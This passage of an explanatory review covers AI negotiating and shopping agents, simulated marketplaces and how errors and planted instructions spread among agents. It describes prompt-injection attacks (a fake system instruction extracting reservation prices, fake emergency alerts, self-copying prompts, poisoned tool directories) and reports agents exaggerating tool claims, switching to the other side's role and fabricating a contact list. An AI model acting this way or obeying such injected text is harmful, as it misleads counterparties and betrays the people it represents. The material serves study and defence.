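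Agents can reach good deals too slowly. Copies of Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, but they took 3.75 rounds and kept only 50.8% after discounting for delay. GPT-5.2 reached almost equally good deals in 2.68 rounds and kept 76.9%. Across all models, the loss after discounting was about a third of the first-best surplus. It ranged from 25% to 39% depending on how patient the two sides were, although Liang and Xu's abstract gives a range of 21% to 34%.

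Whether a real company would lose this much depends on how much each extra round reduces the deal's value. Liang and Xu told the agents to assume a steep reduction, with discount factors as low as 0.4, and they call the discounted figure a stress test. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so two extra rounds hardly matter for a used desk, but they could matter a lot if a manager has to approve every offer or the goods are fresh fish. Rushing can also lead to a worse deal. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, Doubao 2.0 Pro closed its deals in 2.14 rounds on average and captured less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6, which took 4.39.

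An agent loses almost nothing by bargaining for another round, so a company can instruct its agent to act more patiently than the company really is. In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience was the strongest influence on who got the surplus. It accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain, but the design explained only about 15% of all the variation. The agents also knew for certain each other's discount factors, which measure patience, whereas in an open market an agent has no reason to believe another agent's claim to be patient.

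### Bargaining over more than the price

The buyer and seller of a desk have only the price to settle. Many deals have several terms, which lets the agents increase the surplus as well as divide it. Suppose a late checkout costs an inn $5 and is worth $25 to a traveller. Adding it to the booking increases the surplus by $20 at any room price, because the price only moves money from one side to the other. The agents will miss this gain if neither finds out what the other cares about.

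*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called AgenticPay, which has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Each agent has private values for terms such as the length of a lease or the right to return a product. The agents exchange messages and proposals for a full contract until both propose the same one or they reach the limit of 20 rounds. Since the researchers know both sides' values, they can calculate the best contract and compare it with the one the agents chose.

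The agents almost always reached an agreement, and 0.6 to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. But the contracts captured 57 to 67% of the possible surplus on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest overall score, 42.3 out of 100.

Liu and colleagues designed that score to fall when the split is unequal as well as when value is lost, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the agents wasted value. Two agents that capture the entire surplus in the first round and divide it 80 to 20 would score about 71, and they would score 20 if one side took everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most efficient contracts most often, in 21% of cases, but many of those contracts heavily favoured one side. Scores were lower still when several buyers or sellers took part.

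These results look much worse than the 95.4% in Liang and Xu's study, probably because the tasks differ. Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas, and the total profit to share depended only on the quantity. In AgenticPay the agents have to discover what the other side values, and they tend to settle on a plausible contract before they do. Most business contracts are more like AgenticPay in this respect, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that agents negotiate well.

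Liu and colleagues also had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but slip an extreme clause into its message, such as a right to refunds for a century. The two models they tested as sellers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, consistently refused, so the question of whether such a clause would bind the seller did not arise.

### Warmth, dominance and planted instructions

Project Deal's participants described their preferred style in a short interview. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied what people can achieve when they put more work into an agent's instructions. They held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote, tested and revised instructions. The agents then bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament. The tournament and a preliminary round produced 180,098 negotiations.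 A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pushing one's own interests).

Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points than cold agents in the deals they made on the rental contract or the job. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they closed, but they lost much of this advantage because their negotiations broke down more often.

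MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents from the competition. The Art of the Deal had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached deals readily and claimed a good share of their value, so an agent can be both warm and dominant.

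The entrants chose their own wording, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully people wrote them. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore show a correlation between warmth and better results, which doesn't establish that adding a few friendly phrases will improve an agent. Their finding on dominance also seems to conflict with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions made no clear difference. But a tournament of this size can detect effects too small to show up among 69 people, and a strategy that someone has tested and revised differs from a request to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

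The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one. The message added that the answers "will not be visible to me", according to MIT Sloan. If the opponent complied, the list revealed its reservation price, and Inject+Voss rejected anything worse than the final offer. Knowing the other side's reservation price pushes a towards 1 for a seller and towards 0 for a buyer.

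Inject+Voss did not win the competition, because the organisers also ranked agents by how satisfied their opponents were, and on that measure it came in the bottom 4%. (Other language models supplied these ratings, which matched human ones only moderately well.) A seller who will never deal with the buyer again would face no such penalty. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to work out its goals, how much each issue mattered and its walk-away price before every negotiation, and to keep this plan hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93% of the agents, as Vaccaro and colleagues report. By preparing carefully and hiding its plan, NegoMate claimed almost as much value as Inject+Voss did by cheating, without annoying its opponents.

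### Whether better models make markets less equal

Several of these experiments support the worry that people with better agents will take money from people with worse ones. Stronger models got better prices in Anthropic's office market. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of the same Qwen model and found that the larger ones bargained better as both buyers and sellers. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 got 52% of the surplus as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini got 35% in the same role.

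All three comparisons have a clear result when the two models come from the same family. When the models come from different companies, general ability is a poor guide to how well they bargain. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the flagships of OpenAI and Google. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators, found that more capable models did not negotiate better. A user who chooses the model with the highest scores in mathematics or coding may therefore not get the best negotiator.

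The worry is also about the gap between agents, which can shrink even as every agent improves. The worst losses in these experiments came from agents that overspent or sold below cost, and newer models have almost stopped doing this in tests. People who rely on cheap agents gain the most from that change. The models in Liang and Xu's study also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. Where theory predicts that an impatient buyer gets about 13% of the surplus, the buyers' agents got 40%, and where it predicts that a patient buyer gets about 91%, they got 71%.

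The right baseline for "less equal" is also unclear. People differ in how well they haggle too, and Anthropic ran no market in which its employees bargained for themselves. An agent might well help someone who hates haggling. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several leading language models and a set of Bayesian agents, programs that use statistics to update their estimates as they bargain. The people and the language models earned similar amounts, while the Bayesian agents, which researchers had customised for the game, earned the most. The more worrying gap may therefore be between a company with a purpose-built bargaining system and a customer with a general assistant.

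In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth roughly $2.50 on a $20 item, so it was worth paying for if it added less than that to the cost of running the sale. If the same percentage applied to a $30,000 car, which nobody has tested, the stronger model would be worth more than $3,000, and almost any buyer would pay for it. Falling model prices would close the gap between bargainers only if the best models became cheap too. GPT-5-mini belongs to a tier that almost never accepts a loss-making deal, and it still did worse against GPT-5.2. A consumer with last year's best model could be in the same position against a retailer with this year's.

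Giving both sides the same model would remove that problem but wouldn't guarantee an even split. When copies of Qwen3-Max bargained with each other, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, while with copies of GPT-5.2 the buyer got 38%. Unlike someone buying one sofa, a company that negotiates thousands of contracts can also test many sets of instructions, as the competition's entrants did. And if sellers' agents jointly keep prices high, buyers will pay more however well their own agents bargain.

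Better models therefore need not make markets less equal, but an existing advantage could last because the losers may not know about it. Normally customers leave a product that serves them badly, which pushes its maker to improve it. Anthropic's participants could compare four sets of results, and 11 of the 28 still preferred the ones from the weaker model. An ordinary shopper sees only one price, which looks fine if it is below her limit. To discover that her agent regularly pays 12% too much, someone would have to compare many purchases of the same goods by different agents. Large shops and the companies that run the agents have the records to do this, but little reason to publish an unflattering result.

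## What happens in markets with many agents

When the buyer of a used desk can choose among many sellers, her agent has to find the desks on offer, compare them and decide when to stop looking. Software should be good at this, since an agent can message a hundred shops in the time a person takes to phone one. Competition should also help her, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale. But both advantages depend on the agent comparing offers, because if it accepts the first tolerable one, the other shops put no pressure on the price.

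### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers and businesses both use agents. In the larger version, 100 agents represent customers and 300 represent businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, invented all the customers, menus and prices.

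The market has five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay and receive messages. Only customers' agents can search or pay, and only businesses' agents can send proposals, which list items, quantities and prices. A customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. Unlike A2A, this protocol has specific messages for making and accepting an offer.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase, U, is

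U = V × F − P

where V is what a complete order is worth to her, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas with live music, and the plate costs $11 on average, so V is $22. If she pays $10 at a restaurant with live music, she gains $12. If she pays $9 at a restaurant without it, she loses $9, because a partial match is worth nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

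When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its request, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own keyword searches and page through the results. The commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of amenities.

Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results that an agent received at once, from 3 to 100. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the study, gives these approximate welfare totals for the restaurant market, where the maximum was about 2,200:

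| Model | 3 results | 100 results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | −45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | −8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | −67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | −21% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | −6% |

The post's text gives GPT-5's final total as 1,400, but the description of the post's chart gives about 1,100. The lower figure fits the 44% fall in the paper. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more reasoning.

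Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred and still lost a fifth of its welfare, so searching more widely was not enough to prevent a loss. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context window and make it more likely that a poor offer arrives early. Their abstract describes the decline as performance falling "with scale", but the test lengthened the list of results without adding agents to the market.

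The researchers also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, or "50,000+ satisfied customers". Others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Two versions used prompt injection, one of them disguised as an emergency alert telling agents not to contact anyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the emergency alert, which worked to some extent. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, prompt injection could send every payment to the manipulator. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. The paper lists GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a chart caption in Microsoft's post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

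### The first proposal wins

Replying quickly gave businesses a larger advantage than anything else in the study. When several proposals were on their way, agents accepted the first to arrive in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the trade. Microsoft's post charts results in which GPT-4o always accepted the first proposal and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

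That range doesn't cover all their results. When GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage for the first. The percentages are mostly multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 choices. If an agent takes the first proposal 14 times and the third once, the advantage is 14-fold, but switching one choice from the first to the third would cut it to 6.5-fold.

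The comparison with quality is even less certain. In a related test of whether list order matters, the three businesses were identical, so if their proposals were equally good too, agents lost nothing by taking the first. The experiment shows that agents rarely wait, and the researchers infer that they would also miss better offers. This inference is reasonable, since an agent that has already paid can't benefit from a cheaper offer that arrives a second later. If it is right, a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

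Bansal and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14b, which often failed to complete a payment. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether current agents still accept the first proposal.

Related studies suggest that stopping too early remains a problem. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives a single example, in which GPT-5-mini bought the first gel moisturiser it opened, for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at several and found a suitable one for $13.45. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, reviewed 200 attempts and found that the failed ones often ended after the agent had compared only a few visible products. Agents frequently stated that they had searched enough, in both successful and failed attempts. Stopping early is sensible if the first few products are representative of the rest, but a shop that controls the order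 can put unrepresentative products first.

In a double auction, where buyers and sellers all post offers, markets of human traders tend to settle near the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents converged on that price less well. In *Market-Bench* (2026), 20 agents competed to buy and resell stock. A few kept growing their capital, while most struggled to break even. The test covered one market set-up and six time steps, so it can't show whether the winners would have stayed ahead.

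All these markets are simulations, and their precise figures can mislead. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined a simulated market in which a rule to protect buyers seemed to work very well, but much of the benefit depended on how the researchers programmed the agents. Giving sellers a stronger profit motive also did not consistently raise their profits, which suggests that the agents were not responding to the incentive under study.

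### Competing for an agent's attention

Shops that sell to people pay for good page positions, attractive photographs and advertising. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested which of these work on agents. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the page and bought one item for "a typical person". Each model shopped on 500 such pages per category.

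A conditional logit model fitted to the choices gives each product a score and makes its chance of selection proportional to e raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, which the badge raises to about 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raised a 10% chance to 43%. A "Sponsored" label lowered a 10% chance slightly, to between 8 and 9% across the three models.

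Position had a large effect too. When the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second place of the top row about 27% of the time. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. A shop therefore can't sell one position as the best for every agent. A sponsored product can still benefit from its advertisement, because a better position may outweigh the harm from the "sponsored" label.

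Allouah and colleagues' agents still showed position bias when told to ignore position, and when the page was replaced with a plain ranked list of data. But in Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of the search results. They chose from only three businesses and could ask them questions, whereas the other agents had to choose from the page alone. The marketplace experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate bias.

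Some of the agents' preferences were sensible. They favoured low prices and good ratings, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. But they also made simple mistakes, such as when the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Sellers can also rewrite their listings for agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent the market shares of all eight products and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 shopping trials with the new text. The product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points on average when Claude was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised the share of a phone cover by 23.6 points. Only one seller changed its text at a time,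 so the experiment could not show what happens when competitors respond.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let all the sellers respond and used much newer models. They took ten real data-collection tools that promise information from Amazon and ten that promise it from Instagram, and ran every tool on every request to see what it could deliver. Buyers' agents, running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, then chose a tool for each of 360 questions per platform by reading descriptions of at most 300 characters. Each tool had a seller's agent that was told to get it selected more often, with no mention of honesty, and could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds.

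Tang and colleagues tested five models, and with all of them sellers claimed more for their tools over time, including results the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. Buyers ended up doing slightly better in 11 of the 16 markets that used those four models, probably because fuller descriptions helped them pick out the good tools.

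With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the market broke down. Sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools looked alike, and one tool that couldn't answer any questions won customers by calling itself a product scraper. Buyers then chose whichever tool was listed first in 61 to 79% of cases. The share of Amazon questions answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%.

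In a shorter rerun, a one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tools return made the Gemini sellers' exaggeration mild again, but a dishonest vendor would leave that instruction out. Buyers in the experiment saw no reviews, vendor names or usage counts, any of which might have helped them avoid bad tools, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model. A real market with mixed sellers and a record of past performance might hold up better. The result still shows that even good buying agents can't choose well when the listings no longer contain useful information.

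### The advantage of model-written text

A seller can gain an advantage just by having a language model write the listing. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, reported that models prefer descriptions written by models to those written by people. The later published version covered 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. For each item, five models each wrote a description to compete with a human one. The same models then chose between the human and model descriptions, with each pair shown in both orders.

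*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculates those results from the original counts. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones in 77 to 95% of trials, depending on the model. Human judges preferred GPT-4's version only 36% of the time, so the models were not simply choosing what people would consider better writing.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model favours its own prose. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. One model-written listing may therefore appeal to many buyers' agents, although the best position on the page depends on the model. If so, someone who writes her own listing would be at a disadvantage with all of them. However, these tests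 used models from the GPT-4 generation, and across the runs that recorded the effect of order, order alone decided the choice in a median of 40% of items.

### Why errors may not average out

A large market could correct many of its agents' mistakes if those mistakes were unrelated. One agent might overvalue a hotel room while another undervalued it, and the average of their estimates would be close to its true value. Errors do not cancel out this way when agents make the same mistake, which is more likely when many of them rely on the same few underlying models (model monoculture).

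Suppose n agents estimate what a room is worth. Each agent's error has variance v, a measure of how widely the errors spread around zero, and any two agents' errors have correlation r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they are identical. To find the variance of the average error, add the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different agents, each equal to rv, and divide by n²:

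[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. With 1,000 agents and r = 0, the variance of the average is v/1,000. With r = 0.3, it is v(0.3 + 0.7/1,000) = 0.3007v, about 300 times larger. If a single agent is typically wrong by $10, averaging 1,000 estimates reduces the typical error to 32 cents when r = 0, but only to $5.48 when r = 0.3.

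At r = 0.3, a thousand agents are about as accurate as 3.3 independent ones. Ten agents bring the variance down to 0.37v, and adding more can't bring it below 0.3v. Using different models lowers that limit. If half the agents used one model and half another, with a correlation of 0.3 within each half and none between them, the limit would be about 0.15v.

Simulations give some idea of how similarly agents running on the same model can behave. *MatrAIx* (2026) gave simulated shoppers different personalities and asked how they would react to a price. When the shoppers ran on GPT 5.5, 98.3% said they would hesitate, compared with 27.0% on Claude Opus 4.8. On Opus, cost-sensitive shoppers hesitated less often than those who preferred premium goods, the opposite of what their descriptions would suggest. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the assigned personality did. The shoppers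 only answered survey questions, so the figures do not measure r for real agents.

When many agents use the same model, an update to it can also change their choices all at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of Allouah and colleagues' shop to favoring those in the top row. Sellers could lose customers on the day of such an update even if their products and prices stayed the same.

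People fear that agents in financial markets will interpret the same news in the same way and sell together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents buys or sells one share, with an even chance of either. If they decide independently, the number of sellers typically differs from 500 by about 16. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, it typically differs by about 274, which could mean 774 sellers and only 226 buyers. The price then has to fall until other traders want the remaining shares. Herding, in which traders follow one another instead of their own information, can deepen the fall if agents treat the lower price as a reason to sell. The sellers in *Toolflation* behaved similarly when they copied their most popular competitors.

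Sudden falls of this kind can happen without language models. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a plunge in US share prices that mostly reversed within about half an hour. A crash caused by language-model agents is still a prediction. The experiments on shared preferences involved simulated shops and surveys, not securities, and the correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. For such a crash to happen, many firms would have to hold similar investments, give their agents similar instructions and let them trade without a person's approval. Even then, an exchange's circuit breakers could pause the selling. If the shared model's interpretation of the news were correct, a fast fall would bring the price to its proper level sooner.

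## How misunderstandings and planted instructions pass between agents

Agents that share a model can make the same mistake without communicating. Agents that exchange messages can also pass mistakes to each other, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Mistakes often spread this way without an attacker.

### One word, two meanings

Suppose a furniture shop's agent orders 200 chairs from a manufacturer's agent for a sale that opens on Saturday 14 November. The shop's agent enters Friday 13 November in the order form's "deadline" field. The shop uses "deadline" to mean the day goods arrive, but the manufacturer uses it to mean the day they leave the factory. The manufacturer's agent sees that the chairs will be ready on the 12th and accepts the order. The chairs leave on Friday and spend three days on the lorry, so they arrive on Monday, after the opening weekend.

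Each agent acted correctly on its own reading. The message was in the right format, and neither had a reason to ask a question. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that two companies can understand differently. They also note that a dishonest counterparty could exploit such a difference.

Fixed formats mainly solve a different problem, which is missing information. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. If the chatbot passes on the request in prose, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the departure airport is blank, so the booking agent stops and asks. A program can easily detect a blank field, but not that "13 November"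 means something else to the other company.

To prevent that, the shop and the manufacturer must agree on what their terms mean. They could replace "deadline" with "leaves factory by" and "arrives by", then run both agents on sample orders before trading. Reid and colleagues recommend shared definitions and joint tests, though they give no figure for how many errors these prevent. Companies that have never dealt with each other have neither, so an agent in an open environment would have to restate the term in full, for example "the chairs reach our warehouse by 13 November", and wait for the other agent to confirm it.

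### Agents that change sides

An agent can also lose track of whose interests it represents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) describe an agent that was booking a hotel room for a customer and began to talk like the hotel. It proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers call it echoing when an agent drops its assigned role and copies the other side's.

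The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer's agent and a seller's agent dealing in hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and the other agent saw only its messages. GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had switched roles.

The rate depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, echoing occurred in 64 to 73% of conversations, depending on the product, compared with 2 to 10% for GPT-5. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Two older open models from Meta echoed in only about 10% of cases, so general ability does not explain the differences. Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because models see more examples of the company's role in training.

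Echoing began on average between the seventh and eighth turn. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when the agents were settling the deal. The cause could be the length of the conversation or something about closing a sale. The researchers found all these cases among conversations that ended in a booking, sale or contract, so a company that only counts completed deals won't notice the problem.

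The obvious remedies helped only a little. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning made no difference. A customer's agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations after being told that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Reminding agents of their role every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

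A fixed reply format that made the agent state its role before each message worked best, reducing echoing to 9%. The researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so the 9% can't be compared directly with the overall rates. They left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining tools with a fixed format. GPT-4o, which judged the conversations, agreed with humans in only 91.1% of the 150 that people checked, so where the reported rate is below 10%, some of the echoing may be GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study and among the least affected, which gives some reason to expect lower rates from 2026 models.

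### Loops, invented details and false agreement

Two people who misunderstand each other usually notice or give up, but agents may continue until something stops them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyers' agents that kept asking for a discount stopped only at the 30-round limit. Such a limit is a crude defence, but an ordinary program can enforce it whatever the agents write.

Loops become harder to break when agents leave evidence for one another. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it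 for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have made the error easier to find. The Village already used models from several companies, but this did not prevent the error.

The same thing can happen between the two sides of a deal. Suppose the manufacturer's agent invents a delivery date, the shop's agent repeats it, and the manufacturer's agent takes the repetition as confirmation. The date now seems to have two sources, although the manufacturer's agent made it up.

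Asking several agents to vote is a common way to catch errors, but they can agree on a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance if the questions had few possible answers. Models also tend to move towards the majority view in discussion. Making each agent answer before it sees the others' answers removes the pressure to conform, but not the errors that the models share.

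### When a message contains an instruction

Ordinary software keeps the program separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives its principal's instructions, the record of the conversation and the counterparty's latest message as one stretch of text. Developers train models to give the principal's instructions priority, but this learned behavior can fail.

An agent has to follow some instructions from the other side. The shop's agent has to answer "Please send the delivery address" to receive the chairs, but it should refuse "Please send the prices your other suppliers quoted", which has the same form. It has to judge whether each request serves its principal, and prompt injections are written to make it judge wrongly. In Magentic Marketplace, they worked on the weakest models but rarely on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

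A good score on one such test is weak evidence of how a model will do on others. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement was to be expected because the four tests covered three different kinds of risk, but a company still can't pick the safest model from a single test's ranking.

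A compromised agent can pass a planted instruction on to other agents. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads one on a timber supplier's website and then writes to the shop's agent. The shop's agent checks the login and signature, and both are genuine because the message came from the manufacturer's agent. But these checks do not show whether that agent is still working for the manufacturer. The shop's agent may also have access that the manufacturer's agent lacks, such as to the shop's customer records. Security engineers call an agent that uses its powers to carry out an unauthorised request a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, since developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a request.

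A planted instruction can also copy itself, much as a computer virus does. An agent that reads it both carries it out and includes it in messages to other agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) named this kind of attack between agents and found systems of several agents highly susceptible, even when the agents did not share all their messages. The Morris-II study of email assistants, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), had already defined self-copying prompts. In its test over a chain of 20 steps, the success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

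### Tests on newer models

Those models are now old. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested later ones with ideas that spread by persuasion. Six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one of them a belief and the aim of spreading it, and allowed it only to send direct messages. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the belief.

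The researchers tested two mostly harmless beliefs, about the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, that a particular country or AI should dominate. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The mostly harmless beliefs spread much more widely. One group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents stopped coding to plan a project on recording whale sounds.

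When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the beliefs seldom got past that second agent. Agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to infect, which is mildly reassuring for trade, where an agent usually has a specific job. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, call the risk "real but currently limited". The six agents in their study shared a project and had no reason to distrust one another, unlike agents bargaining for different owners. Trading agents also have to read messages from strangers, some of whom will try to mislead them. Reid and colleagues report that researchers counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

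### When an infection grows

A simple formula from the study of epidemics shows why the same instruction could die out in one network and spread through another:

R = c × p

Here c is the number of agents an infected agent contacts before someone stops or resets it, and p is the probability that each contact becomes infected and passes the instruction on. R is the average number of new infections each infected agent causes.

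Suppose p is 10% and each agent contacts five others, so R is 0.5. A hundred infected agents infect 50 more, those infect 25, and the outbreak ends after about 200 infections in total. If each agent contacts 20 others, R is 2. The first hundred infect 200, those infect 400, and the fifth round alone adds 3,200. The instruction is equally persuasive in both cases, and the outbreak grows in the second only because each agent has more contacts.

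The formula assumes that every contact is with an uninfected agent, but in a real network many contacts would already be infected, so growth would slow. It also uses one average p for all agents. Suppose half of them run on a model that is never infected and half on one that is infected in 20% of contacts. The average p is 10%, and with eight contacts R is 0.8 if the agents mix at random. But if the vulnerable agents deal mostly with each other, R among them approaches 1.6 and the infection grows.

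R doesn't measure time either. Agents can exchange messages in seconds, so five rounds might pass before a person reads the first alert. It also leaves out changes in the instruction as agents reword it, and agents that recover when their memory is cleared and then catch it again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes both mutation and recovery in its account of how such problems spread. R also counts infections rather than harm, and a thousand agents that praise whales could do less harm than one that empties an account.

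### Shared tool directories

Agents can also receive the same planted instruction without contacting each other, if they all use the same tool. Developers publish tools for agents on MCP servers, and public directories list these servers. An agent reads both a tool's description and its results, so either can contain an injection. If a thousand agents rely on one currency converter, whoever takes over that converter can send planted instructions to all of them, even if their owners have no connection with one another and have vetted their own agents carefully.

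Reid and colleagues worry that agents increasingly supply the tools in these directories. They cite research from the UK AI Security Institute, in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. In the original study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), those figures cover only servers created in January 2025 and February 2026, respectively. The share across all servers in the study was 28%. The study also detected AI assistance, most often from Claude Code, which people commonly use to write software they have planned themselves. The figures therefore show that AI helps build many new tools, but not that agents are publishing tools without human direction or that the tools are harmful.

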